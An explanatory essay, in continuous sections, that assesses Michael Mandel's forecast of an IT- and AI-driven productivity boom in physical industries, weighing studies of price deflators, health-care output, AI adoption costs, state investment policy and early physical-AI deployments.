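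Productivity growth slowed among both leaders and followers, in the fast-growing industries and in the others. For manufacturing as a whole, labor productivity growth fell from about 3.5% a year before 2007 to near zero after 2010. Large companies can generally afford any software on the market, so a lack of access to IT is unlikely to explain their slowdown.

The result changes when Lashkari and Pearce rank firms by productivity instead of size. The most productive firms kept growing, as Mandel would expect if they had adopted better tools. But these firms are generally small, and the group changes a lot from year to year, so some may belong to it only because they had a good year. The company data also leave out privately owned firms, which include most of the small manufacturers Mandel wants to help.

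Lashkari and Pearce themselves attribute the slowdown to research becoming less productive. Companies spent more on research and development as productivity growth declined, and a given increase in that spending was associated with a smaller gain in productivity than before 2007. Research is different from buying IT, and neither of their tests measures firms' IT use. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that more spending on technology will restore the old growth rate.

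### Prices that miss better products

Another possibility is that factories improved but the statistics didn't capture it. To measure real output, statisticians divide an industry's sales by a price deflator. If televisions get better while their price stays the same, the deflator should fall, because buyers are getting more for their money. If it doesn't fall enough, measured output and productivity growth will be too low.

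Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, looked for such errors by comparing consumer prices with the producer and import prices used for industry statistics. BLS adjusts consumer prices for quality more thoroughly, using detailed statistical models of product features for 36 of 273 consumer categories but only three narrow producer categories. Between 1997 and 2023, the consumer price of televisions fell 15.4% a year, while the matching producer and import prices fell about 1.7% a year. If a manufacturer's television sales stayed at $100 million, its real output would rise 18% in a year when calculated with the consumer prices, but less than 2% with the producer and import prices.

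The effect on productivity is smaller, because the same error also hides improvements in the parts manufacturers buy. Allowing for this, Atalay and colleagues estimate that official figures understate multifactor productivity growth in manufacturing by 0.8 percentage points a year. The gap is 1.7 points for durable goods such as cars and machinery, and 0.4 points for nondurable goods such as food and chemicals.

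The error could explain a slowdown only if it grew over time, but it shrank. In durable goods it fell from 1.9 points a year in 1997–2009 to 1.5 points in 2009–2023, and in nondurable goods from 0.6 to 0.3. After correcting for the error, manufacturing's multifactor productivity growth still drops from 2.3% a year to 0.6%. Gordon and Ryu reach a similar conclusion about labor productivity. Their price corrections raise growth after 2010 from −0.3% to 0.7% a year, but make the slowdown slightly larger.

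Better deflators would also do little to close the gap between digital and physical industries. The largest error by far, 5.8 points a year, is in computers and electronics, which Mandel counts as digital. Atalay and colleagues attribute nearly all of manufacturing's multifactor productivity growth since 1987, and its later slowdown, to that one industry. In the official figures, productivity in the rest of manufacturing barely grew over the whole period, except for modest growth in a few years in the early 2000s. Those years fall within 1998–2004, the forecast's benchmark period, so the benchmark is already high.

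### Health care may have been improving all along

Outside manufacturing, Atalay and colleagues find no comparable error: official figures overstate productivity growth there by only 0.1 percentage points a year. But their method can only detect improvements that one price index captures and the other misses. If both indexes miss an improvement in medical treatment, for example, comparing them won't reveal the error.

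Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Growth in the U.S. Medical Care Sector*, measured health care by its results. They started with the cost of treating patients for about 260 conditions. They then estimated how much of the two-year rise in life expectancy between 2000 and 2019 came from medical care, and put a dollar value on each healthy year gained. By this measure, health care productivity grew about 1.7% a year, compared with 0.16% in the official figures, or 38% instead of 3% over the 19 years.

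The estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a healthy year and how much credit medicine gets for longer lives. Depending on those assumptions, official figures could understate growth by anything from zero to more than five percentage points a year. Statisticians also don't measure the output of law firms or steel mills by the well-being they produce, so the 1.7% can't simply replace the official number when comparing industries.

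Even so, the study weakens Mandel's case in health care, where he and Swanson expected the biggest surge. Ackley and colleagues point to better treatments for heart disease, cancer, hepatitis C and HIV. If these treatments raised productivity while hospitals were spending little on IT, there was less stagnation to blame on a shortage of IT. IT may still have contributed to some of the treatments, for example through drug research. The estimates also end in 2019, too early to show whether productivity growth in health care sped up after the forecast.

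## Mandel's case for AI and the evidence so far (2025–2026)

By 2025 Mandel saw AI as a new reason to expect physical industries to recover. In *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, published that June, he wrote that AI would bring "especially important" gains to manufacturing and construction once companies could combine it with future advances in robotics. He was more cautious than in 2017, when he and Swanson had expected the boom to start that year. He now called AI adoption "costly and slow" and did not say when the boom would start.

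### Bottlenecks and the pace of adoption

Mandel expects slow progress because most work consists of many steps, and speeding up one of them exposes the next bottleneck. A drug company can use AI to write marketing presentations faster, but its clinical trials will take just as long and cost just as much. AI can help with the trials too, though Mandel expects that work to be much slower and more painstaking. If AI suggests new treatments for cancer or Alzheimer's, the company will need more laboratory research and more trials to test them.

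Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters in physical work. Suppose a builder needs 1,000 hours to finish a house, and 100 of them go on bricklaying. A machine that lays bricks five times as fast changes the total as follows:

hours needed = 900 + 100/5 = 920

productivity gain = 1,000/920 − 1 = 8.7%

Even if the walls took no time, productivity would rise by only 11%. To double it, the builder would also have to speed up most of the other work.

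Research on American factories supports Mandel's view that adoption is costly. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that AI at first made businesses less productive and less profitable, with the losses concentrated among older ones. Among businesses that survived, those that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster over time. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity dips before it climbs. The dip occurs because a firm pays for equipment, training and reorganization before the benefits arrive.

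This is direct evidence about a physical industry, but it predates ChatGPT and so covers older kinds of AI. The later gains may also overstate what a typical factory could expect, since businesses that failed drop out of the comparison. The J-curve is a risky argument for an optimist because, without a date by which the gains should appear, any disappointing figure can be explained away as the bottom of the curve.

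Mandel used the bottleneck argument against Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Mandel thought this far too fast. He argued that AI could also create jobs by modernizing housing, transport, child care and elder care, whose prices Americans complain about most. He also expected that limits on immigration might leave the country short of graduates, since foreign-born workers had filled a third of the net new jobs for people with degrees since 2019.

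So far, the overall job figures favor Mandel. His *The Next Phase of the AI Revolution* (2026) reported that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 was 7.1% in July 2026, down from an average of 8.3% in 2025. It also reported that software employment had risen over the year, even though AI had "clearly transformed" programming. But the Progressive Policy Institute cites a Stanford study that measured a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2025. Both findings can be true, because young people who can't get one kind of job may find another. The five-year period in Amodei's forecast also doesn't end until 2030.

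Mandel's reply to Amodei weakens his own case. If bottlenecks slow job losses, they also slow productivity growth, and building sites probably have more bottlenecks than offices.

### A larger role for government

In October 2025 Mandel (2025), in *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors*, recommended five kinds of state policy:

- Tax incentives to attract AI start-ups and data centers.
- Partnerships with universities on AI research.
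- Energy policy that speeds up new power plants and grid connections, and makes large customers commit to paying for the capacity they ask for.
- Subsidized training for workers and AI courses in schools.
- AI extension programs, which would help small and midsize businesses learn to use AI.

Of Mandel's proposals, extension programs are aimed most directly at physical industries. He models them on existing programs that help small factories and farms keep up with new developments. He thinks small companies lack the resources to follow the latest AI tools in their industry, and he sees product development as a promising use for those tools. Food companies can use AI to find ingredient combinations that might sell, and manufacturers can use it to build fewer physical prototypes. PepsiCo and Toyota already use AI in product development.

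Mandel would direct the programs at industries where productivity growth has lagged, and gives these figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Labor productivity growth per year | Manufacturing | Crops and livestock | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003 | 4.6% | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 2003–2013 | 2.2% | 1.8% | −1.3% |
| 2013–2023 | −0.6% | −1.1% | −0.2% |

In manufacturing, these rates compound to gains of 57% in the first decade and 24% in the second, and a loss of 6% in the third. AI could restore earlier growth in factories and on farms, but construction barely improved even in its best decade, so AI would have to produce faster growth there than before.

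To show that extension works, Mandel cites a 2024 estimate that manufacturing extension programs saved manufacturers $2.6 billion, generated $5 billion of investment, and created or preserved 108,000 jobs. None of these figures measures productivity. Mandel also does not compare the companies that got help with similar ones that did not, and a company that seeks advice may already be planning to invest. He says only that AI extension programs "could" have a similar effect if states run them well.

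Most of the other tools help states attract the AI industry itself. New Jersey's tax credit, one of Mandel's examples, requires a company to create at least 100 full-time jobs and invest at least $100 million, which rules out the small builders and farmers he worries about. By his own definition, digital services can reach customers anywhere, so a farm doesn't need a data center in its state to use AI. Hosting data centers can still be worthwhile, though it doesn't make a state's farms more productive. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the data center industry supports about 74,000 jobs and adds $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy.

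The case for national investment is stronger, because someone has to build the computing capacity that all industries will use. Mandel told PYMNTS in March 2026 that funding for AI infrastructure is "essential" and that without it "we cannot increase the productivity" of the lagging industries. He wanted the federal government to set goals for AI infrastructure, computer chips and advanced manufacturing, and state and local governments to do more of the financing and experimenting.

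This is a much larger role than he gave government in 2017, when he and Swanson mostly wanted lower taxes, lighter regulation and better networks, and expected companies to do the rest. Both programs include training, research and tax incentives. The new one mainly adds government advice for individual businesses and direct state investment in technology. PYMNTS reports that Mandel no longer thinks the country can rely on private capital alone.

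Mandel also said governments should evaluate AI policy by whether it raises productivity in lagging industries, improves wages and widens participation in the economy, as well as by how much they spend. By this standard, a record year for data centers would not count as a success if productivity in construction and farming stayed flat. The standard would be more useful if Mandel had given a target and a date. A single good year would be weak evidence that a policy worked, because productivity in farming and construction can jump for unrelated reasons.

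### What Mandel takes from China and Europe

China is Mandel's main example of active local government. In *What America's Governors and Mayors Can Learn from China's Local-Facing Investment Strategy*, Mandel (2026) argues that China's technology investment is far more decentralized than most people realize. The central government sets broad directions, and provinces and cities compete to build the industries. In the PYMNTS interview, he compared the system to state-supported venture capital.

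According to the press release for the Progressive Policy Institute's *Governors and Mayors Must Step Up to Counter China’s Local Tech Investment* (2026), Chinese local governments spent 844 billion yuan on science and technology in 2024, about twice as much as the central government. It also reports that net investment by U.S. state and local governments fell from 1.0% of GDP in 2005 to 0.7% in 2025. Mandel puts the shortfall at $110 billion a year.

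Mandel does not want American states to copy China outright, because its local governments have borrowed so heavily. The International Monetary Fund estimates that they added 16 trillion yuan (roughly $2 trillion) of debt in 2024 and 2025. That is about 8 trillion yuan a year, nearly ten times their science and technology budget, so most of the borrowing probably paid for other things. PYMNTS also mentions overcapacity and uneven returns among the drawbacks of the Chinese approach.

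The Chinese example fits only part of Mandel's program. Cities such as Shenzhen and Shanghai are paying for chips, electric vehicles and satellites, and the smaller city of Weihai supports carbon fiber, all to build advanced industries. Helping thousands of ordinary builders and farmers adopt a technology is a different task, and the amount a government spends on chip design is a poor guide to how well it would do that.

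Mandel uses Europe as a warning about regulation. He told PYMNTS there was "no sign in the data" that several layers of rules had sped up European productivity growth. This is a fair reply to anyone who promised that restraining large technology companies would make Europe more productive, but it doesn't show that the rules caused Europe's slow growth. Rules for technology giants would also have had little direct effect on construction or farming.

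### The data that physical industries lack

In August 2026 Mandel added another explanation of why AI might reach physical industries late. Developers trained the first generation of models on text from the internet, which he calls "the low-hanging fruit". No comparable store of information exists on how materials behave, how factories run or how patients respond to treatment. Some of this information is scattered across departments and formats within a company, and much of it "simply doesn't exist yet". Companies would have to collect the missing data themselves, including data on rare but important events, which is slow and expensive to gather.

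This changes the 2017 argument considerably. Mandel and Swanson expected cheap sensors and fast networks to turn physical processes into data that software could then analyze. If Mandel is now right, sensors are only the first step, because a company may have to record a process for years before the data contain enough failures to learn from.

Mandel's solution is "AI sovereignty", a loose term for a company's control over its data and the AI it uses. He reasons that a manufacturer won't spend heavily on collecting data if its AI supplier can use that data to help competitors. In a Foundation for American Innovation survey he cites, 56% of business owners and senior executives worried about this. A company can protect itself by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. It can also buy a cloud service with stronger privacy guarantees.

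However, keeping data private makes rare events harder to learn from. If a dangerous fault occurs once every ten years on each machine, a factory with 20 machines will record two cases a year, while a supplier with data from 2,000 machines will record 200. Protecting data encourages each company to collect it, but pooling makes it more useful, and Mandel does not say how to get both. The problem is worst for the small firms that extension programs are supposed to help. An adviser can show them how to use existing tools, but that doesn't help when nobody has the data to build the tools they need.

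Robotics companies have begun to collect some of the missing data by recording people at work. In *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response*, McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) describe this as a new form of extraction and call for stronger labor laws. A photograph with their article shows factory workers in Tamil Nadu, India, wearing head-mounted cameras that record their movements. Mandel is concerned with protecting a company's data from competitors and does not discuss what the company owes the workers who produce that data.

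### Where the money is going

The *Investment Heroes* reports, PPI's annual ranking of the companies that invest most in the United States, show how far the AI boom is concentrated in digital companies. Mandel and Fung (2025), in *Investment Heroes 2025*, found that the top 25 invested $403 billion in 2024. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, the total in the 2026 edition rose 29% to $520.4 billion for 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $269 billion, 61% more than the year before.

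These percentages imply that the four companies accounted for about $102 billion of the $118 billion increase, or 87%. Investment by the other companies on the list, including manufacturers, power companies and retailers, grew only about 7%. The pattern resembles the information gap of 2017, when digital industries accounted for 88% of the growth in IT investment. The 87% and 88% figures are not strictly comparable, since the ranking covers buildings and all kinds of equipment, not just IT.

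PPI interprets the new data centers as creating the capacity to extend AI beyond software and office work. That is reasonable, because a hospital or builder can rent computing power without owning any. But because the capacity can be rented, the ranking can't show who uses it, and a data center that serves programmers counts the same as one that serves factories.

McCullough and colleagues report that investment in robotics start-ups grew 185% in 2026, to about $10 billion a quarter. By comparison, the four technology companies invested an average of $67 billion a quarter in the United States in 2025.

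### Physical AI on sites, in factories and on farms

Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. In *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey (2026) reports that analysts and industry representatives think a breakthrough comparable to ChatGPT is imminent. In *The Robotics Bottleneck*, Pethokoukis (2026) is more doubtful about humanoid robots and thinks their commercial use may be at a very early stage.

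Max Levin surveyed the field for PPI in September 2026 in *The Physical AI State of Play*. Levin shares Mandel's division between digital and physical industries but looks much more closely at the machines. He thinks cheaper sensors and better computer simulations of physics could speed up adoption. His examples include:

- Construction: Bedrock Robotics fits excavators with cameras and laser sensors, and has used them under human supervision on a 130-acre site. A bricklaying robot called WLTR lays 108 square feet an hour, about as much as five bricklayers, with one worker watching.
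- Manufacturing: First Solar's new Louisiana factory uses AI to spot defects in solar panels and guide technicians as they adjust the equipment.
- Agriculture: John Deere sells tractors that drive themselves, so far mainly for tilling, and Carbon Robotics sells a machine that finds weeds with cameras and kills them with lasers.

These machines exist and do useful work, which was not true of much that Mandel and Swanson described in 2017. But most of the examples show what a machine can do at one task, and the bricklaying arithmetic applies to all of them. An excavator that needs one person to watch it also saves little labor until that person can watch several. First Solar's factory is new, so comparing it with older plants would mix the effect of AI with that of newer equipment and a better layout. Levin himself writes that physical AI "has yet to show clear effects on productivity or labor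 markets" and that in manufacturing it has spread plant by plant.

Levin's figures for construction also need care. Output per hour fell 8% over twenty years while it rose 40% in nonfarm business, and construction prices rose 117% compared with 58% for the economy. He calls falling productivity a key reason for the high prices. But if the construction price deflator overstates inflation, measured productivity is too low. Levin also puts part of the blame on land-use rules and the small scale of building firms, which robots would not change.

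Levin's policy proposals partly overlap with Mandel's. He wants a refundable tax credit for small and midsize firms that adopt robots, including firms that rent them, and safety standards for autonomous machines on job sites. He would also restore federal research funding to its pre-2025 level. A credit for renting robots would reach a small builder more directly than a tax break for data centers, but it would help only where a suitable robot exists.

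Driverless taxis have the best published measurements of any AI deployment in a physical industry. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported in late 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. Such cars were experimental in 2017, so this is real progress, and fewer crashes mean lower repair and medical costs. But Waymo's figures cover only safety. Measuring productivity would require dividing the number of rides by the total hours worked by everyone who cleans, charges, repairs and monitors the cars.

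The Progressive Policy Institute cites a European Investment Bank report on many kinds of companies, 12,000 in the European Union and 800 in the United States, which found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% without reducing employment. If every physical firm adopted AI over five years and gained the same 4%, productivity growth in physical industries would rise by about 0.8 percentage points a year, close to the 0.9 points Mandel assumed in 2016. But the boost would end after five years unless the tools kept improving, while the 2017 forecast required it to last fifteen. Roofers and nurses may also gain less than workers at the average firm in the study, because they do less of their work on a computer.
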